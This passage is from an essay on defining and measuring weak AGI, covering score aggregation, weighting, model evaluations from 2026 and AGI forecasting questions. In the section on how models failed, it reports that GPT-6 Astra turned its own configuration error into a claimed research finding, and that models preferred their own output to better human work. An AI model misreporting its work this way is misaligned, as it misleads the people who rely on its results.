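M(r) = ((s₁^r + s₂^r + … + sₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When r is 1, M(r) is the ordinary average. As r falls, low scores pull the result down more. M(r) approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum score as r decreases without limit. Fourati averages M(r) over r from −1 to 1 to get his final score.

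| Exponent | Uneven system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 69.7 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 67.1 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 64.0 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 60.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 56.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fourati's final score** | **63.6** | **7** | **24** |

Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues report. The system with ten professional fields loses only six points, because even its worst result is well above zero. GPT-5 loses more than half of its score, mainly because it got zero for storing memories. In a simulation, Fourati raised that score from 0 to 30. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the score from his method rose substantially.

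The method can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Fourati applied it to 17 benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 averages about 58 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 57. Their geometric means are about 40 and 42, so Claude moves ahead. Most of the change comes from a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2.

The main weakness of Fourati's numbers is his treatment of zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This choice largely determines the result. With 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39 rather than 16, and its final score about 36 rather than 24. Few memory tests are precise enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one hundredth.

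Fourati also argues that his 24% for GPT-5 is realistic because it is close to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because his figure and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and the same model's scores would not have been close to 24% if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

In the paper that Aguilera Briones criticises, Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded the main point, that a simple total can hide critical failures. They write that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would be impaired by a form of "amnesia", so they publish all ten scores along with the total. They also say that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones argues that this freedom makes the definition less stable, because the list of abilities comes from psychology but the person applying the definition still chooses the weights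 and the combining rule.

The dispute doesn't affect what qualifies as AGI under their definition. AGI requires an average of 100%, which is possible only if every score is 100%, and then all the means give the same result. Fourati's criticism applies to claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there. Because "most" in the definition of weak AGI allows some failures, the breadth rule can change whether a system qualifies.

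### Diversity and stability

A test for weak AGI has to include very different kinds of work, and this variety makes the result more sensitive to how the tester combines the scores. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this effect in benchmarks that combine several tests into one ranking of models. They call a benchmark diverse if its tests rank the models in very different orders.

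Seven of the benchmarks average the scores. For these, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers in a test's answer key with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that test closer together, which reduces the test's influence on the average, but should leave the models in the same order on that test. They then searched for the mix of these changes that would alter the final ranking most. The more diverse the benchmark, the more its ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of change and 0.77 on another. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six quite different tests, a model could move 86% of the way from one end of the ranking to the other.

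The other 11 benchmarks rank models by how often each one beats the others. Adding a model can therefore change how the existing models rank, even if their scores stay the same. In one example, adding a new model breaks a tie between two others because one beats it on all nine tests and the other on only six. The correlations between diversity and instability were weaker for these benchmarks, at 0.61 and 0.50.

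The 86% is a worst case, because the search could randomize nearly all of a test's answers, which is close to deleting the test. When at least half of the answers in every test had to stay correct, a model could still move 45% of the way through the same ranking.

These results are about rankings. A verdict on weak AGI avoids part of the problem, because whether a system performs as well as the median accountant doesn't depend on which other AI systems take the test. But the weights still matter more when the fields are varied, because a system is more likely to pass some and fail others. A tester could get a very stable verdict by testing ten kinds of programming, but only about programming. It is better to keep the variety and check how much the verdict depends on the weights.

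### When one weak field blocks the rest

Within a single job, one missing skill can make all the others useless. A system that calculates pay perfectly but can't read a scanned timesheet can't complete the payroll. When each step depends on the one before it, as here, it is sensible to use the lowest skill score as the score for the whole job.

When the fields are separate jobs, the lowest score is usually the wrong basis for an overall verdict. A firm that wants its accounts done has no reason to care that the system is bad at designing bridges. Requiring median performance in every field would also change the definition of weak AGI, which requires it only in most fields.

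Some weaknesses affect many fields. A system with a poor memory might do badly at office administration because it forgets standing arrangements, and at customer support because it forgets what a customer said last week. This is the best argument for a rule like Fourati's, but if the tasks are realistic, the results in those fields already reflect the poor memory. Subtracting more points for it would count the same weakness twice. If the tasks are too short to reveal a poor memory, the tester should include longer ones or require a separate memory test.

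A weakness also matters less if the system can get around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. One example is a model that searches the web because it can't reliably recall what it has learned. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people could live with obviously general systems for a hundred years without any passing the ten-ability test.

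The objection is persuasive when the standard is professional work. If a system can do an accountant's work at a normal price by using notes and web searches, relying on them is not a defect, since accountants rely on files too. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that using very long documents in place of memory fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. If they are right, a task list with enough long projects will reveal that weakness.

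For some uses, a weak result should block approval however good the others are. Reynolds imagines a law firm that wants an AI assistant for employment-law research on termination clauses and on the notice owed to employees. The assistant does well on termination clauses, but 18 of its 200 memos on notice still contain serious defects after lawyers have reviewed them. If the firm wants to use the assistant for both, success on termination clauses can't make up for the failures on notice. Reynolds also treats any citation that leads nowhere as a "red line", which no number of good memos can offset.

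A definition of weak AGI could include a similar limit, such as requiring a system to pass in most fields and score no lower than the 25th percentile in any. The uneven system would fail because of its score in office administration. This limit makes sense if people are likely to use a system for everything once someone has called it general. But it is an extra condition, and the definition should state it separately.

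### Uncertainty and other reasonable weights

The ten percentiles are only estimates. Suppose each has a standard error of eight points, which means that the true figure is within about 16 points of the estimate 95% of the time. Engineering design, at the 55th percentile, then has about a 27% chance of really being below the median. Customer support, at the 40th, has about an 11% chance of being above it. If the errors are independent, these are the chances that the system really passes a given number of fields:

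| Fields passed | Chance |
|---|---|
| More than half | Almost 100% |
| At least eight | 74% |
| At least nine | 8% |

The verdict is less certain with employment weights, because the eight passed fields have 55% of the workers, which is close to half. If they each employ the same number of people, engineering design has about 7% of the workers, and counting it as failed would lower the share to 48%. There is about a one-in-four chance that the true share is below half. The uncertainty may be larger than this, since a fault in the harness could affect all ten fields at once.

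Reynolds suggests a way to report results like this. His law firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3% and sets the rules before seeing any results. A claim is "supported" if even the pessimistic end of the estimate meets the requirement, "defeated" if even the optimistic end misses it, and "unresolved" otherwise. One defective memo in 200 supports the claim, because the true rate is probably below 2.35%. With two in 200, the true rate could be as high as 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved. By a similar rule, the claim that the uneven system passes most fields is supported when fields are weighted equally and unresolved when they are weighted by employment.

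The tester should also check the result under other reasonable weights. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries, quotes a warning by Andrea Saltelli, an expert on such checks, that without them a combined index can be "constructed to tell any story". The index passed its own checks, one of which changed the two largest weights by five percentage points. A check that small would be misleading for the uneven system. Changing the two failed fields' combined weight by five points in either direction keeps the passing share between 75% and 85%, but weighting the fields by employment reduces it to 55%.

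*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) goes much further, comparing 42 versions of its scores that combine seven ways of preparing the data, three sets of weights (one of them random, within limits) and two kinds of average. Random weights are a useful addition, but they shouldn't replace weights that somebody would defend. If every possible set of weights for the ten fields were equally likely, the two failed fields would together have 45% or more of the weight only about 4% of the time. A tester who relied on random draws could therefore dismiss weights based on employment as an outlier, although they are one of the most natural choices.

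Working out which weights would change the verdict is often more informative. The uneven system passes "most" of the work as long as the two fields it failed, customer support and office administration, have less than half of the total weight. It can meet a 90% requirement only if they have 10% or less. Anyone who disputes either verdict then has to argue about how much of the work those two fields make up.

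Some indexes don't use hand-picked weights. Epoch AI, for example, fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks and estimates one overall score for each AI system. It publishes a margin of error with each score, but the scores can change when it adds new results. Highly specialised systems may also score low despite being excellent in their own field. An index like this is useful for following progress, but without a human baseline it can't show whether a system is weak AGI.

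Whatever method testers use, they should publish the result and margin of error for every field, because an average can hide large changes in individual fields. If a new version of a system gains 20 points in half of its fields and loses 20 in the others, its average stays the same, but it may now fail several fields that it used to pass. With the full results, readers can see these changes and recalculate the verdict with their own weights.

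## Judging the systems of late 2026

In September 2026, two technology executives said that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, posted "AGI has arrived."

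Gary Marcus replied within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Even OpenAI's leaders didn't agree on whether the term was useful. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

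Two Australian researchers gave Information Age different reasons for doubt. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such a failure counts against weak AGI only if people do the trivial thing for a living. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good objection to Brockman's claim, but it applies equally to the claim that AGI has not arrived.

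AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to supply the missing test. Its report of 10 September compares Astra's published results with tests proposed since Turing's day. These include Nilsson's employment test and a set of ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality. The society concludes that AGI has no generally accepted test and that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The only evidence in the report's table for Turing's own test comes from earlier GPT models.

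The report is a fair reply to Brockman and Huang, but most of its scores have no professional baseline. Astra got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Neither score shows how an experienced office worker would do. The 59.3% the report lists for Agents' Last Exam is OpenAI's own figure, and Snorkel AI's page lists 42.6% for the same model on version 1.1, so the model's own score is uncertain too.

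### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models more directly, by giving them work that its own staff do and judging the results as it would judge an employee's.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small trial from February 2026 in which Anson Ho, a senior researcher, gave AI agents three tasks. The first was to rebuild the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. The second was to write a newsletter article about a survey. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds, and the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site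 and made up the footnotes.

By October, Epoch had expanded the trial to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

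The graders used a rubric based on what Epoch expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every product if a person had submitted it.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

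The 17-point gap is surprising because the two leading models are roughly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had announced a record index score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* a few days earlier. An overall score can hide different strengths. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra had a better overall score than Fable 5.1 and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering. Epoch's tasks also involve judgement about design and research, which automatically graded benchmarks mostly leave out.

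### How the models failed

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. On open-ended work, they made mistakes that an experienced colleague would often notice quickly. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

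Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart contained too much information to be easy to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. In November, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

They also preferred their own output to better human work. This may be the most serious of these failures for a system that works alone, because more attempts won't help much if it can't tell which one is best.

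### What one employer's tasks can show

A model that could meet Epoch's standard on half of such work would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing all 11 tasks. The result is therefore strong evidence that current models can't do most of Epoch's work to its standard in one attempt, but much weaker evidence about whether they are weak AGI.

Epoch is a small research organisation, and its tasks include no tax returns, insurance claims or nursing notes. Hong and colleagues explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task is sensible if the aim is to track what remains difficult, but it means that the finding of "no task at employee standard" results partly from the choice of tasks. If the chart task were restored, the best models would pass perhaps one task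 in 12.

Full marks is also a hard standard to meet, even for a good employee. Suppose a rubric has ten items and the employee satisfies each one 95% of the time. If the items are independent, the employee gets full marks on only 60% of tasks and would fail the other 40% under the rule applied to models. A model that satisfies each item 82% of the time gets full marks on 14% of tasks.

Epoch's employees don't normally work under that rule. Ho writes that he usually gets a lot of helpful comments on a draft, whereas the models in the later tests got none. A manager can send a draft back for changes without judging its author to be below the median.

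The contractor result may be closer to the right comparison, since a contractor who analyses data centres does the task for a living. Epoch's employees may well be better than most people who do similar research, since they had to compete for their jobs. A test that graded every task against both standards would show how much of the failure is due to the choice of comparison group.

### The evidence in favour

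The best evidence for weak AGI is that experts now usually prefer AI's work on self-contained tasks. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval in April. An average win rate this high shows that the system passes most tasks, though a lower one might not.

To see why, let f be the share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 at least equals the median expert. On those tasks, its chance of winning or tying is at most 100%. On the others, its chance is below the 57.5% expected from equal quality if 15% of comparisons end in ties. The average is therefore at most f × 100% + (1 − f) × 57.5%. For this to reach 84.9%, f must be at least 64%. The experts were more experienced than the typical member of their professions, so the true share is probably higher.

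This assumes that the graders judged the substance of the work and not its polish. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as it improves on such tests, but they don't think high scores imply that it can do digital professions from start to finish.

OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score for Astra. The newsletter techtrenches.dev questioned the omission, since the company was welcoming the AGI era and GDPval is its own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI may have left the score out simply because models already win most comparisons on GDPval, so another high score would do little to promote a new model. It is still reasonable to assume that the best models of late 2026 do at least as well on these tasks as GPT-5.5 did.

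In mathematics, the systems are well above the median professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Astra also contributed to two new results about prime numbers, of a kind that most professional mathematicians never prove. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. The second result is about unusually large gaps between primes, and in its proof Astra improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

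Astra reached specialist level in computer security too. In one test, it found and exploited two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In biology and medicine, it scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, but these results mean little without working biologists' scores for comparison.

However, mathematics counts for very little if tasks are weighted by hours. If mathematicians do one in every thousand hours of cognitive work, surpassing all of them adds only 0.001 to a system's total.

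Software is a larger field, and some people who work in it think AI has already reached a professional level. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and used it on every practical task its writers could think of. They concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right".

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) seems to contradict this. Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. But few AI engineers invent training methods, and most spend their time preparing data, running training jobs and finding faults. A system could do that work as well as the median engineer and still fail Owen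 and Bye's test, which is closer to a comparison with leading researchers.

### Longer and harder work

Results are much lower when the work is longer or more specialised. Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. On GDPx, whose makers looked for very hard tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Kan and colleagues think safety filters lowered both scores.

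The newest result, from early December, comes from ORGWorld, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete a simulated nine-hour workday in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

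GDPval leaves out this kind of work, so the best score is good evidence that at least one system can handle more than well-defined assignments. The gap between the models also shows why general statements about "AI" can mislead. But an employee who completed only seven workdays in ten would soon lose their job in most offices, though the simulated days may be harder than real ones. Professionals would have to work the same simulated days before anyone could say whether 69.6% is above or below their median.

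Better tests may not settle this quickly. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### "Almost" and "barely competent"

Mollick and Forrester both gave verdicts on the latest systems, and the difference between them comes mostly from their definitions.

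Mollick's "almost" refers to his computer-only definition of AGI, which requires matching most human experts. He tried Fable 5.2 on work from several fields. It turned a small USB keyboard with a few lighted keys into a game console with six games, apparently without public instructions to follow. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. For the plan, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. Mollick stopped before finding out whether it could run the business.

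In the most informative trial, Fable built a website about a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It wrote a piece on each of the 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version of the site was dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but it hadn't noticed either one itself. Epoch's graders saw the same weakness when models preferred their own work to something better.

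Mollick's trials cover a wider range than Epoch's. But he chose the tasks himself, knew who had done the work, and didn't have professionals do the same tasks. His "almost" is an experienced teacher's impression, and a blind comparison could show that it was too generous or too harsh.

Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, says AGI is here but "just barely competent". In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic, and perhaps superintelligent. A system in the first stage works within one domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and recognises some gaps in its knowledge.

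Forrester thinks Astra meets this description. Its clearest success was building tools, since it wrote its own programs while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. It learned within a session but kept nothing afterwards, and it did not collaborate reliably.

None of these criteria compares Astra with a person. A system that builds tools, learns and asks sensible questions would be "competent AGI" in Forrester's sense even if it did every professional task worse than the median professional. Forrester's use of "competent" is unrelated to the 50th percentile in Levels of AGI. Its first stage also requires only supervised work in one domain, although its definition requires autonomous work across domains. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down a year in advance, but its verdict is almost irrelevant to a professional standard.

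### The definition part by part

The evidence supports different verdicts depending on how a tester fills in the general formula. The table starts with the version that current systems meet most clearly, then changes one part at a time.

| Part changed | Choice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clearly described office tasks; experienced professionals; the median; more than half of tasks | Met | GPT-5.5 equalled the median expert on at least 64% of such tasks |
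| Task set | Whole freelance projects | Not met | Fable 5.2 matched the professional on 41.3%; an equally good system would reach at least 50% |
| Task set | Work with other people, or projects lasting months | Not measured | The main tests leave this work out |
| Task set | All cognitive work | Not measured | It includes the work in the previous row |
| Comparison group | All adults | Met | Most adults can't do these tasks at all |
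| Comparison group | Employees of a selective organisation | Not met | No model met Epoch's standard, though on Epoch's own tasks |
| Pass mark | Usable work | Met | This is usually easier than matching the median expert |
| Pass mark | 90th percentile | Not measured | GDPval has one expert's answer per task |
| Breadth rule | At least 90% of tasks | Not measured | The true share could be anywhere from 64% to 100% |
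| Breadth rule | More than half of tasks in every occupation | Not measured | An overall average can hide failure in a few occupations |

The pass mark makes a large difference in other data too. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI models of late 2025 produced "minimally sufficient" work, a grade of 7, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", was never above 50%, however much time they had. A median professional's work would presumably fall between those grades, and the same models might have passed or failed depending on where it fell. The best current models are about a year newer and would probably do better at both levels.

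The table also combines results from different systems. The success on office tasks came from GPT-5.5, and the score on freelance projects came from Fable 5.2. A definition of weak AGI doesn't allow this, so a formal verdict would require one system to take every test. The combination is harmless here if Fable 5.2 would also pass the office tasks in the first row, which seems very likely.

The row for all cognitive work represents weak AGI, and its verdict is "not measured". A rough calculation shows that the missing evidence could decide the verdict. Suppose clearly described tasks make up 40% of the hours people spend on cognitive work, longer projects done mostly alone make up 35%, and work with other people makes up 25%. Suppose also that a system reaches the median on 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second, which together account for 46% of all the hours. If it also reached the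 median on a fifth of the work with other people, its total would rise to 51%, and it would pass a requirement of more than half.

These numbers are guesses, and small changes matter. If clearly described tasks were 30% of the hours and work with other people 35%, the system would have to reach the median on over a third of the work with other people. Under a 75% requirement, though, it would fail in both cases, even if it did all the work with other people perfectly.

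On this evidence, the systems of late 2026 have reached the level of the median professional on most clearly described computer tasks. Nobody has shown whether they have done so on most cognitive work. If "most" means three-quarters or more, they probably fall short. They almost certainly fail the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's much stricter definition. A system at the 90th percentile on 90% of a designer's tasks should match or beat a typical professional at least 81% of the time. Fable 5.2's rate on the Remote Labor Index, which consists largely of design and media work, is about half that.

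### Why informed people disagree

People who have seen the same results still disagree, mainly about whether working out what someone wants is part of the task. When Mollick got a dull website, he wasn't sure whether to blame Fable's taste or his own instructions. GDPval removed most of this ambiguity by giving the system full instructions. Epoch kept it by giving models the context a new employee would have and expecting them to work out the rest. GDPval will therefore seem more relevant to someone who thinks of AI as a tool for people who know what they want, while a manager who hopes to delegate the whole problem will care more about Epoch's tests.

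They also disagree about feedback. Fable fixed each fault in the Auden website within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, so a rule that allows two rounds of comments might turn many of Epoch's failures into passes. Employees get comments too, so the rule is fairly reasonable. But if the comments have to come from someone who could have done the work, the system hasn't matched them, and an employer still has to pay for that person's time.

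Many people judge AI mostly by the work they know best. The engineers at Latent Space work in a field where AI companies have concentrated their efforts and programs can check many of the results. Researchers at Epoch see more failures because more of their work depends on judgement. Both groups may be describing their own occupations accurately, but they have little evidence about insurance or teaching.

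Commercial interests probably affect the public claims as well, though that doesn't make the claims false. OpenAI sells Astra, Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, and Forrester's article ends by offering clients a guidance session.

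## Writing a forecasting question and deciding when it is met

Forecasters can use a definition of weak AGI only if it comes with rules about who will check it, by what date, and what happens if nobody does. The best-known attempt is Anthony's question on Metaculus, which opened on 18 January 2020. It asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A single system has to do four things:

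- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

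None of these is professional work. The question describes them as easy for a typical college-educated person, though that description doesn't quite fit the SAT score, which three-quarters of students don't exceed.

### How a question can stay open

The main obstacle on the SAT is now the question's requirement that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. School mathematics should be easy for GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. But developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a current model's training data probably includes far more than ten exams. Outsiders can't check, because developers don't publish a full list of the data.

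The Montezuma's Revenge requirement could keep the question open for years because nobody runs the test. AI researchers once cared a great deal about the game because the player has to make many correct moves before earning any points. Developers now prefer newer games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, and have little reason to spend 100 hours of play on this one.

The system must also be "unified", so the same system that takes the tests has to be able to, for example, talk through an SAT answer or say how a game is going. Suppose a language model writes a small program to play the game for it, much as Astra wrote its own programs while playing ARC-AGI-3. Judges might disagree about whether the model and its program are one system or two. The clause can also be too easy to satisfy, because a developer could train one network for exactly these four tests, and it would be unified without being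 good at anything else.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Its judges are trying to catch the machine, and they can change their questions after seeing a weak answer, while an exam's questions are fixed.

Some forecasters take these details seriously. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market that referred to the Metaculus question, commented that they had bet "no" because of the game and the "unified" clause.

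### Answering the title

Other forecasters may read the title, think about when AI will become fairly general, and never consider the Atari game. The list of "key factors" on Anthony's page in October 2025 suggests that many do this. Users had voted on the likely effects of a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and more reliable AI agents. Another factor, an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, had 22 votes. None of the factors concerned the game, the SAT or the Winograd schemas.

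The forecast dates are also hard to explain by AI progress alone. When the question was new, the forecast was for around 2050, judging by a later article in which The Decoder reported a date of January 2026 and called it about 25 years earlier. At another point the median was 18 October 2025. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. These are the readings since the start of 2025, with approximate dates:

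| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Not shown |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

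The median on Anthony's question was 2026 in early 2025. By the following June, Anthony's reading was February 2027, and a year after that Metaculus showed June 2028. The date more likely slipped because each month passed without a complete demonstration than because forecasters became more pessimistic about AI, which improved very quickly during those 16 months. The latest Metaculus median is about ten months earlier than June 2028, probably because of the strong models of 2026.

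Metaculus also has a question about the first "general" AI, which requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, assemble a model car, and score highly on academic and coding tests. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the median forecast for this question moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030, while the "weakly general" date moved by only six weeks. This difference would be hard to explain if both forecasts followed AI progress alone, though a date that is already close has less room to move.

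By October 2026, a quarter of the probability in the forecast for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of it probably came from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. The rest may have come from people who expected a judge to decide later that an existing system had already qualified.

### How wording moves a forecast

The AI Impacts survey gives the clearest evidence that wording matters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 AI researchers took part in October 2023, and that each question about general human-level performance went to a random subset of them. The question about every task (high-level machine intelligence) got 1,714 answers, and the one about every occupation got 774.

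| Survey or question | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts (2026) | Most panel members agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
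| The same panel's superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations was more than 60 years in all three surveys that asked about both, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. In the version about occupations, before giving their forecast, people had to predict when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date.

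Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, while the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. "Will it happen by 2030?" may therefore attract more cautious forecasts than "When will it happen?", even if the criteria are identical.

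The latest figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel date from April and May 2026. The panel's definition is easier to meet than "every task" in most respects, because it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and accepts a higher cost. The experts' median date is still three years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023. But the two groups contain different people, and the panel's question adds a vote, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone became more pessimistic.

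The panel's date of 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. That implies only a 40% chance by 2050. Combined with the panel's 75% chance by 2065, under the same condition, this puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to separate questions may not come from the same person.

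These dates may be too late. In the same survey, experts expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. We can't tell from errors in forecasting software benchmarks how far to move a date that depends on every office occupation, but these errors make 2050 look more like a cautious guess than a central one.

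### Forecasting a vote

The panel's question is when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. This is easy to settle by counting votes. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2035 might reasonably answer 2040, because colleagues will take time to agree on the evidence.

An earlier survey by the same panel had trouble with this. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the survey's report treated the answers for "rapid" as probabilities of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 20% of the panelists to call it rapid. The forecaster would answer 20% for "rapid", although their probability of rapid progress is zero.

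A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* says the Forecasting Research Institute agreed to correct a related description in its report. The commenter was less sure that the percentages weren't probabilities, but the wording supports the complaint. The title of a question about a vote should mention the vote.

### Who decides

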